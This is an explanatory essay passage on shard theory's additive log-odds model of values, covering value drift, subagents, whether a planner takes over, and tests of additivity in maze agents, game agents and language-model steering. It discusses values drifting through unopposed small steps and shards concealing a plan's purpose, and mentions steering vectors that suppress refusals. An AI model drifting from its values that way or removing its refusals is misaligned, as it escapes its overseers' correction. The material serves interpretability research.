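Turner defines value drift as a substantial change that reinforcement causes in the balance of power among the shards active in everyday situations. In the additive model, drift is a change in the log-odds that the agent's shards produce in the contexts it usually encounters. Turner's example is cocaine, whose very large reward creates a shard that is unusually strong and active in an unusually wide range of situations.

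Turner's longer example is Alice, an atheist who is dating Rick, who is religious. Reinforcement gives Alice shards for making Rick happy and for having him like her. Converting would achieve both, but her other shards would oppose a plan to change her beliefs for his sake. He suggests that the Rick shards therefore bid for going to church, which the other shards accept because it's respectful, it might be interesting, she can always leave, and it's time with Rick. Churchgoing then brings its own rewards, Alice develops a religion shard, and eventually she converts.

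Suppose the Rick shards add 3 to the logit of either option, and Alice's atheism subtracts 8 from converting but only 1 from going to church. She would convert with probability 0.007 and go to church with probability 0.88. If each visit strengthens a religion shard that adds 0.2 to the log-odds of converting, then the probability that she converts when the question comes up is 0.5 after 25 visits and 0.95 after 40. The additive model can produce this part of the story without a world model. A soft veto on the last step doesn't prevent it if the agent can get there through steps that no shard strongly opposes.

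The model doesn't explain why the Rick shards would hide the plan's purpose. As a reader of Turner's post pointed out, if shards score whole plans using one shared world model, the atheism shard should oppose "go to church and end up converting" as strongly as converting today. Turner, who had already admitted to being confused about how this works, replied that some planning is probably subconscious, so certain uses of the world model might not be visible to every shard. Another reader thought no hidden plan was needed, because Alice considers fragments, such as being close to Rick in church, and builds her plan from the ones that all her shards tolerate. Turner wasn't convinced, but this kind of drift can happen without deception, as in the numerical example above. Deception would need something more, such as shards that score a plan's description instead of its predicted outcome.

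Turner also uses the update rule to propose a defence against drift. An update depends on which gates are open, and the gates respond to the agent's representation of its situation. Suppose a kidnapper stimulates someone's reward circuitry to turn them into an addict. If the victim could convince their own brain that they were rescuing a puppy at that moment, the reward would strengthen their altruism instead. Turner considers this impractical for people. A reader pointed out that it also requires the agent to detach its thinking from reality whenever the reward arrives, which would make it useless if such events were frequent or unpredictable.

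### Shards as subagents

A rival view treats the parts of a mind as agents with their own goals. Chan distinguishes shards from these subagents because shards may be mere reflexes, may be inactive most of the time, and are learned, whereas subagents may be innate. The contrast is weaker than it sounds, since one writer on subagents replied that his are also mostly inactive, that they send competing bids to a selection mechanism, and that some only carry out reinforced strategies out of habit.

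The additive model can include a subagent as a shard whose score for a plan depends on how well the plan serves its goal. The additive and subagent views differ if subagents also have their own beliefs. Another participant in the discussion found this plausible, because people remember different things in different emotional states, and different shards are active in those states. For example, one shard might favour quiet and expect the beach to be empty, while another favours company and expects it to be crowded. Each scores the trip 2, for a total of 4, though no single forecast would satisfy both. The sum still determines what the agent does, but it is no longer the expected value of one utility function under one set of beliefs, so the agent can be wrong about its own plans even in a fixed context.

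### Does the planner take over?

Ruthenis accepts much of shard theory's picture of how agents start out but expects that stage to be temporary. In *Value Formation*, an agent begins with heuristics that each respond to part of the world model and recommend actions. They settle conflicts through a shared channel that carries each one's activation strength. Training then builds a general-purpose search, which takes a goal and returns the actions that best achieve it. At first the heuristics control this search by setting its goals, making it avoid some plans, and overriding its results. But the agent can also use the search to infer what each heuristic seems to be for, and then pursue that directly.

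Next, the search combines these goals. If two heuristics serve the same end, the search replaces them with that end and gives it a strength roughly equal to the sum of theirs. Ruthenis's example is a vain man who grew up with expensive cars and silk pillows and concludes that he really values status, so he would now happily trade both for yachts and champagne. Where goals can't be combined, the search adds up the activation strengths and picks plans that keep the expected total low.

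The end state still involves a sum, but the search weighs all the goals at once instead of only the currently active ones. In the model, this is roughly equivalent to fixing the gates. If the doughnut and thinness gates were both held at 0.5, eating would be 0.5 logits behind waiting in every room, and the trader could no longer profit by moving the agent between rooms. In these terms, Ruthenis claims that a capable agent's gates gradually stop mattering, leaving one utility function.

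Under Ruthenis's rule for goals that can't be combined, a search that only tries to keep the doughnut heuristic's activation low would rate avoiding bakeries as highly as eating a doughnut. The heuristic is inactive after the agent eats the doughnut, but also when there is no doughnut around. The shard theorist who replied to the post called this goal bizarre. Ruthenis answered that his argument only requires shards to favour some states of the world over others.

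The deeper disagreement is about why the heuristics would lose control. The shard theorist saw the search as a tool that shards use, and distrusted arguments based on what would be advantageous in training. Ruthenis's best reason is that explicit goals work in unfamiliar situations. A camper alarmed by crunching noises at night can work out that the point is to avoid an ambush, then choose a campsite away from a noisy waterfall or teach a child what to listen for, which a reflex that responds only to the noises can't do.

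This shows why an agent would benefit from working out what its reflexes are for, but it doesn't show that the agent would then discard them. People who know why they fear spiders usually go on fearing them. The two accounts differ on what happens when a cue loses its purpose. If expensive cars stopped signalling status, the man in Ruthenis's example would lose interest in them at once, whereas someone with a car shard would still want one until new experiences weakened the shard.

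## How can the model be tested on a trained network, and what have tests found?

Ruthenis's forecast is about agents more capable than any described so far, but researchers can already test whether influences add in any network whose logits they can read. We know the doughnut agent's gates and scores, so we can use it to see what results such a test would give.

### A test with four rooms

Before looking at any behaviour, the researcher writes down two cues, the gate each should open, and the pair of actions to compare. Here the cues are a doughnut in view and a mirror in view, and the actions are eating and waiting. The researcher also decides how large an interaction would count as a failure, say half a logit, because the interaction will not be exactly zero in any real network.

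Next, the researcher generates many room layouts and makes four versions of each, with neither object, only a doughnut, only a mirror, or both, keeping everything else the same. The researcher uses the network's logits to compute the log-odds of eating over waiting in each version, then calculates the double difference from the four log-odds. The double difference is zero if the mirror changes the log-odds by the same amount with and without the doughnut.

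Suppose 100 layouts give an average double difference of −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The standard error is 0.8/√100 = 0.08, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.26 to 0.06. This interval lies within the half-logit margin and is small compared with the mirror's own effect of −3, so the influences are close to additive on average. However, reading logits involves no sampling noise, so a standard deviation of 0.8 means that the cues interact in some layouts. If half the layouts gave +1.5 and half gave −1.5, the average would be zero even though the influences interacted in every layout.

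A researcher who can only watch the agent must estimate the log-odds from counts. The variance of the double difference is roughly the sum of the reciprocals of eight counts, one for each action in each room. In 1,000 visits to each room, the doughnut agent would eat about 13 times in the room with only a mirror. The standard error is 0.33, which gives an interval of ±0.65, and those 13 meals account for two thirds of the variance. This is precise enough to detect a mixture, whose double difference is about 1.8, but an interval of ±0.1 would take about 43,000 visits to each room. Strong vetoes are the hardest to test this way, because the agent almost never takes the vetoed action. A greedy agent's choices reveal only which action has the higher logit.

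### Predicting rooms that nobody used for fitting

With only two cues, a model with an interaction term always fits all four rooms perfectly, so those rooms can't test it. Comparing it with the additive model requires at least three cues. Suppose some rooms also have a fire alarm that closes the doughnut gate, as in the earlier example. The researcher fits the additive model to the four rooms with at most one cue, and fits a second model, which allows every pair of cues to interact, to the seven rooms with at most two cues.

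| Room | Actual log-odds of eating | Additive prediction | Prediction with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doughnut and mirror | −1 | −1 | used for fitting |
| Doughnut and alarm | 0 | 2 | used for fitting |
| Mirror and alarm | −3 | −3 | used for fitting |
| All three | −3 | −1 | −3 |

The additive model is wrong by 2 logits in both rooms that contain a doughnut and an alarm. The model with pairs correctly predicts the eighth room, which was left out of the fit. It would always fit the other seven at least as well as the additive model, so only its prediction for the eighth is evidence for it.

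Additivity with the chosen gates fails if the double difference exceeds the margin by clearly more than its error, the excess recurs in new layouts, and it makes the additive model predict logits in unseen rooms less accurately than a model with interactions. A researcher could still keep the additive model by changing the doughnut gate to "doughnut and no alarm". This is fair if the model with the new gate predicts logits well in rooms that weren't used to choose the gate, such as rooms with two doughnuts and an alarm.

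### Wrong gates or a missing influence?

With enough actions, the pattern of errors can show whether a different choice of gates could repair the model. Suppose the agent can also take a photograph, and the shards' scores relative to waiting are as follows:

| | Eat | Leave | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doughnut shard | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Thinness shard | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum, with both objects in view | −1 | 1 | 1 |
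| Distracted agent, both in view | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Vain agent, both in view | −1 | 1 | 3 |

The distracted agent differs from the sum by 1.5, −0.5 and 0, which is −0.5 times the thinness shard's scores. Its thinness gate therefore opens only halfway when a doughnut is in view, and the contributions still add. The vain agent differs from the sum only in its logit for photographing, which is 2 higher. No gate values for the two shards can produce this. Tripling the doughnut shard's contribution would add the 2 for photographing but also add 4 to eating, and cancelling the 4 with the thinness shard would change the logit for leaving. This agent needs a third influence, perhaps one for photographing itself with a doughnut.

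This check requires at least two more actions than shards. With only three actions (eating, leaving and waiting), the two shards can reproduce any error. The check also works if the researcher has blended the shards, because blending doesn't change which patterns they can jointly produce.

### The maze

The regression that predicted where the maze-solving mouse would go is an additive log-odds model. During training, the cheese always lay in or near the top-right corner. Turner's team then ran the network in 10,000 mazes with the cheese anywhere and kept the 5,239 in which the paths to the cheese and to the corner split. They modelled the log-odds of reaching the cheese as a constant plus a weighted sum of three distances: from the cheese to the corner in a straight line (weight −1.41), from the splitting point to the cheese in steps (−0.58), and from the splitting point to the cheese in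 a straight line (−0.52). All three weights are negative, so the network reaches the cheese more often in mazes that resemble its training. Removing the distance from the cheese to the corner lowers the model's accuracy from 82.4% to 75.9%, while removing either of the others lowers it by less than one point. In a second batch of mazes, removing the straight-line distance from the splitting point to the cheese did not lower accuracy, so the evidence that this distance influences the network is weak.

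This regression assumes that the distances add, and the team didn't report an interaction term for any pair of them. Accuracy is also a weak measure of how well the sum fits. If the mouse would reach the cheese with probability 0.8 in some maze, even a perfect model would be wrong there a fifth of the time. The 17.6% of wrong forecasts could therefore come from chance, interactions or missing cues. Using six distances raised accuracy to 84.1%, but some of the weights then had the wrong sign, which is common when several inputs measure nearly the same thing.

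The team also edited mazes by hand. When they lengthened the path to the cheese but kept the straight-line distances the same, the network reliably became less likely to step towards the cheese. Making the same edit in mazes with the cheese near the corner and in mazes with it far away would complete a four-condition test. The team suspected that logits at the splitting point would show some effects more clearly than counts of how often the network reached the cheese, but collecting them would have taken much more work.

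Researchers who later studied the same network removed all the walls and found that the cheese changed the mouse's moves only when it was nearby. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to detect whether the maze contained cheese. Wherever the mouse stood, the probes were perfect in most layers and 90% accurate at the output. The network therefore detects cheese even when the cheese doesn't affect the mouse's moves, so the gate has to depend on distance as well as on the presence of cheese. Without walls or cheese, the mouse clearly preferred the top-right corner only when it was near the edges of the maze. The pull toward the corner seems to have its own gate, so it can't simply be part of the baseline.

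### Additive copies of game-playing agents

Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) fitted additive models to whole policies in *ReShap*. They trained agents with three algorithms: PPO, A2C (another policy-gradient method) and DQN, which learns the value of each action and takes the best. They recorded the states each agent visited in 1,000 episodes and the actions it chose, then fitted simple models to predict the action from a few features. For the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner, they used 16 features from an image-processing network, and for a lunar lander they used 8 physical quantities, such as speed and angle.

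One of these models, logistic regression, has the form of the additive model. Each feature's value acts as a gate, its weights on the actions act as scores, and a softmax follows. Another, a decision tree, asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, so it can represent conjunctions. Qian and colleagues let each copy play and compared its score with the original agent's:

| Agent | Logistic regression | Decision tree |
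|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | 74% | about 100% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | 87% | about 100% |
| Road Runner, PPO | 107% | 103% |
| Road Runner, DQN | 91% | 99% |
| Lunar lander, PPO | 99% | 82% |
| Lunar lander, A2C | 45% | 55% |
| Lunar lander, DQN | 198% | 46% |

The A2C agents in the two Atari games always took the same action, so copying them was trivial. According to the paper's abstract, trees generally do better, but these figures fit the conclusion in its discussion that neither kind of model dominates.

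Additive copies can therefore play nearly as well as the original, or better, in several of these cases, but they don't always make the same choices. The additive copy of the DQN lander scored twice as much as the original yet agreed with it in only 73% of states, compared with 78% for the tree. Qian and colleagues fitted the copies to chosen actions, so the results don't show whether the agents' logits are additive. The Atari features are also hard to interpret as cues, because the image-processing network may already have combined several cues into one feature. The lander's features are separate physical quantities, so its 73% is more informative. However, the tree can also respond nonlinearly to a single feature, so interactions may not account for all of its five-point lead.

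### Why Shapley values don't test additivity

Qian and colleagues also used Shapley values to calculate how much each feature contributed to each choice. A feature's Shapley value is the average change it makes when features are added one at a time, over all possible orders. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) develops a general version of this method for explaining agents' behaviour, the outcomes they achieve and their predictions.

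Shapley values sum to the total they explain for any policy, because this is one of the axioms that define them. The sum is therefore not evidence that the influences add. Beechey and colleagues illustrate Shapley values with a parliament of 100 members, in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can pass a bill and none can do it alone, so the parties' effects don't add. Each party still gets a Shapley value of 1/3, and the three values sum to 1.

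Shapley values can hide an interaction between cues, as in the lever task, where the agent presses when exactly one of two cues, a light and a tone, is on. The log-odds of pressing are −2 with neither cue, 2 with either and −2 with both. If a missing cue counts as off, then with both cues on, the light adds 4 when it joins first and subtracts 4 when it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0, as is the tone's. With only the light on, the light's value is 4. Under the additive model it would be 4 in both cases, so a researcher could look for interactions by checking whether a cue's value changes with the other cues. The check has to use log-odds. *ReShap* calculates Shapley values for action probabilities, and cues can interact in their effects on those even when their effects on the logits add.

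### Language models add by design

The architecture of many language models seems to suit the additive model. In a transformer, each layer computes an output from a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and adds that output to the stream. After the last layer, the network rescales the stream and multiplies it by a matrix to get a logit for every possible next word. Apart from the rescaling, each layer's output therefore adds a separate term to every logit.

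*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025; Nicholas Turner, not Alex) describes a one-layer model whose features have a linear effect on the logits, "modulo a rescaling by the final layer ...". The layer norm divides the whole stream by a measure of its size, so it acts like a temperature that changes with the context. If one context makes the stream twice as large, every contribution to the logits there is halved. The ratios between contributions and the ranking of the words stay the same, but a double difference taken across contexts will no longer be exactly zero. A researcher can avoid this problem by holding the scale fixed while adding up the contributions.

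Olah and colleagues focus on another obstacle, which they call interference weights. A network can represent more features than its stream has dimensions, so the features overlap, and a feature unrelated to a word can still have some weight on it. They trained two copies of a toy model that squeezed 100 features into 20 dimensions, each from a different random start. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the accidental weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. If we read a shard's scores directly off the weights, some will be accidents of this kind. Ignoring small weights doesn't solve the problem, because useful and accidental weights can be the same size in real models. The note is informal, and Olah and colleagues ask readers to give its claims low confidence.

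The architecture guarantees that outputs add, but not that their influences are independent, because later layers read what earlier layers wrote. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared the directions of different layers' outputs over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven families of open models, each layer's output tended to partly oppose the previous layer's. The cosine similarity of neighbouring outputs averaged about −0.2 and went as low as −0.4, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. Outputs of layers further apart were mostly unrelated or slightly aligned. The opposition between neighbouring layers did not appear in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through training but present by 21%.

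When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction roughly in proportion. A proportional correction wouldn't break additivity. If the next layer always removes 40% of what it reads, contributions of 3 and 2 become 1.8 and 1.2, and their sum of 5 becomes 3. The shards' scores are smaller than the first layer's output suggests, but they still add. Patrawala and colleagues also suggest that layers add candidate features and later layers remove the inappropriate ones. If the removal of a feature depends on what else is in the context, that would be an interaction, and the contributions would no longer simply add.

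### When removing a part changes nothing

A natural way to measure a component's contribution is to remove it and see how the logits change. This can go wrong if other components compensate, which researchers call self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains it with a small model. An early component outputs x, which normally equals some number u. A later one adds f, and the result is y = x + f. There are two simple ways for y to stay the same when someone sets x to zero:

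| | f normally | y normally | f after removing x | y after removing x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −u | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 0 | u | u | u |

Removing the early component has no effect under either erasure or self-repair, so the removal test would give it a contribution of zero. Under erasure, the early component never affects the result because the later one cancels it. The zero is misleading under self-repair, where the early component normally produces the whole result and the later one takes over only when the early one is missing.

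Removing both components distinguishes self-repair from erasure. Suppose u is 2 logits in favour of some word. With self-repair, removing either component alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers the result from 2 to 0, so the double difference for removals is −2. With erasure, removing both changes nothing, but removing only the later component raises the result from 0 to 2.

Self-repair is therefore an interaction between parts of the network, but not necessarily between cues. The effects of the doughnut and the mirror could add perfectly in every room even if the network had a spare circuit for each, so the test with four rooms changes the room and leaves the network intact. Removal tests instead show which parts of the network carry an influence, and they must include removing several parts at once.

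### Do steering vectors add?

Researchers can also switch on an influence by steering. They take a language model's average activations on text with some trait, subtract the average on text without it, and add the resulting vector to the residual stream while the model writes. If influences add as logits, applying two steering vectors together should change the log-odds between any two words by the sum of their separate effects.

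Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, extracted vectors for 36 writing preferences, such as rhyming, sarcasm or a formal tone, in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Another language model scored from 0 to 100 how strongly each text showed the trait. Adding a second vector lowered the average score for a trait by 16 to 40 points, depending on the model and the method of combining the vectors. With four vectors, the text from most methods showed none of the requested traits on average.

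Part of this loss comes from how the methods combine vectors. Three of the five average vectors that act at the same layer, so each vector in a pair is applied at about half strength. One method applied each vector at full strength in its own layer, and the scores still fell by 27 points in one model and 19 in the other. The text also became much less coherent, scoring 41 and 48 out of 100. Subbiah and colleagues had tuned each vector to be as strong as possible while keeping the text coherent, so two together probably exceeded that limit.

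A trait's score can fall even when the vectors' effects on the logits are perfectly additive, because the softmax makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose one vector adds 3 to the logit of emoji and another adds 3 to the logit of archaic words, while plain words stay at 0. With the first vector alone, emoji have a probability of 0.91. With both, that probability falls to 0.49 because archaic words are now as likely as emoji, but emoji are still 20 times as likely as plain words.

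Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, had more success. They steered four models towards another language and towards short answers, adding each steering vector at the layer where it worked best alone. Both effects could appear in the same reply, but on average this pair did worse than asking for both in the prompt, and its success varied a lot between languages. Combinations that included a vector for suppressing refusals did better than prompting. Kang and colleagues think the angle between the vectors explains the difference. Most of their vectors were nearly perpendicular, but those for language and brevity overlapped slightly in later layers. With three kinds of vector, this is only a plausible guess.

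Other traits overlap more. *ORBIT* (2026), which proposes rotating the network's activity instead of adding vectors to it, reports a cosine of 0.46 between the vectors for a casual and an empathetic tone, and −0.45 between those for a concise and an expert one. With a cosine of 0.46, adding one vector also moves the stream almost half as far in the other's direction, so adding both overshoots. This resembles the agent that counts a doughnut twice, once by sight and once by smell. The total can be wrong even when the contributions add exactly.

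None of these experiments measured log-odds, though a direct test would take little compute. A researcher could fix a prompt, choose two possible next words, and record their log-odds with no vector, with each vector alone, and with both. Repeating this at several strengths would show whether the vectors' effects add at low strengths but not at high ones, a pattern that would fit the loss of coherence.

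### Telling Millidge's alternatives apart

Millidge gave two alternatives to shards that act on the output. One is a network that first settles on one interpretation of the situation, and the other is a single tangled circuit.

If the doughnut agent settled on one interpretation, it would treat a room with both objects as either a doughnut room or a mirror room. The log-odds of eating would then be 2 or −3 instead of −1, and the double difference would be 3 or −2. Moving the mirror gradually closer would also distinguish the two models. Under the additive model, the log-odds fall smoothly from 2 to −1 as the thinness gate opens, while an agent that switches interpretations jumps from 2 to −3 at some distance.

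Competition between gates could produce the same jump, so behaviour alone can't show whether the competition is over what the agent sees or what it does. To find out, a researcher would need to change the network's interpretation directly and check whether everything that depends on it changes too, including its prediction of future reward and its next move. Turner's team came close to this in the maze network when they found a single channel that seemed to encode where the cheese was and edited it to send the mouse towards chosen places. But a cheese shard acting on the output would also follow the edited location, so the experiment doesn't decide between the two views. The probes are slight evidence against early interpretation, since the network's last layers still carried information about cheese when the mouse was ignoring it.

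A tangled circuit could give a double difference of zero in every room, so the researcher has to damage the network to rule one out. If the agent has separate shards, removing some set of connections should eliminate the doughnut's effect and leave the mirror's effect at −3. In a tangled circuit, any damage that stops the agent responding to doughnuts will also change how it responds to mirrors. Self-repair could hide a separable shard, so failing to find such a set of connections is weaker evidence than finding one.

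Further training can also test the model without damaging the network. A researcher could reward the agent for eating in rooms with only a doughnut. Under the update rule with a fixed baseline, the logits in rooms with only a mirror shouldn't change, because no shard is active in both kinds of room. In Millidge's tangled network, each reward slightly alters everything, so the agent's behaviour in front of mirrors would shift too.

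### Finding shards in the updates

These tests all begin with someone's guess about what the shards are. Jacob Drori's *Operationalizing the definition of a shard* proposes finding candidates from training instead, by treating recurring directions in the parameter updates as shards. An update can contain several of these directions, because one rewarded episode may strengthen more than one influence. Updates that share a direction would then count as the "similar reinforcement events" in Pope and Turner's definition. The post suggests this for others to try and reports no results.

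If someone extracts such directions, they can test the additive model by removing one from the trained network's weights and recording how the logits change in many contexts. If the direction is a shard, its preferences are the same everywhere and only their strength varies. Suppose that when the agent is next to a doughnut, removing the direction changes the logits for eating and leaving, relative to waiting, by −2 and 0.4. In a context where the gate is half as open, the changes should be −1 and 0.2. Changes of −1 and −0.8 would mean that the direction's preferences depend on the context, so it isn't one shard in the model's sense. A shard's effects should also be largest in situations like those where the updates that contained it occurred, which would connect its function to its history.

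Passing this test wouldn't quite prove that a direction is a whole shard. Some of the updates might only have taught the network to recognise doughnuts better. Removing that direction would then partly close the doughnut gate, and the logits would change in proportion to the doughnut shard's scores, just as they would if the direction were the shard itself.
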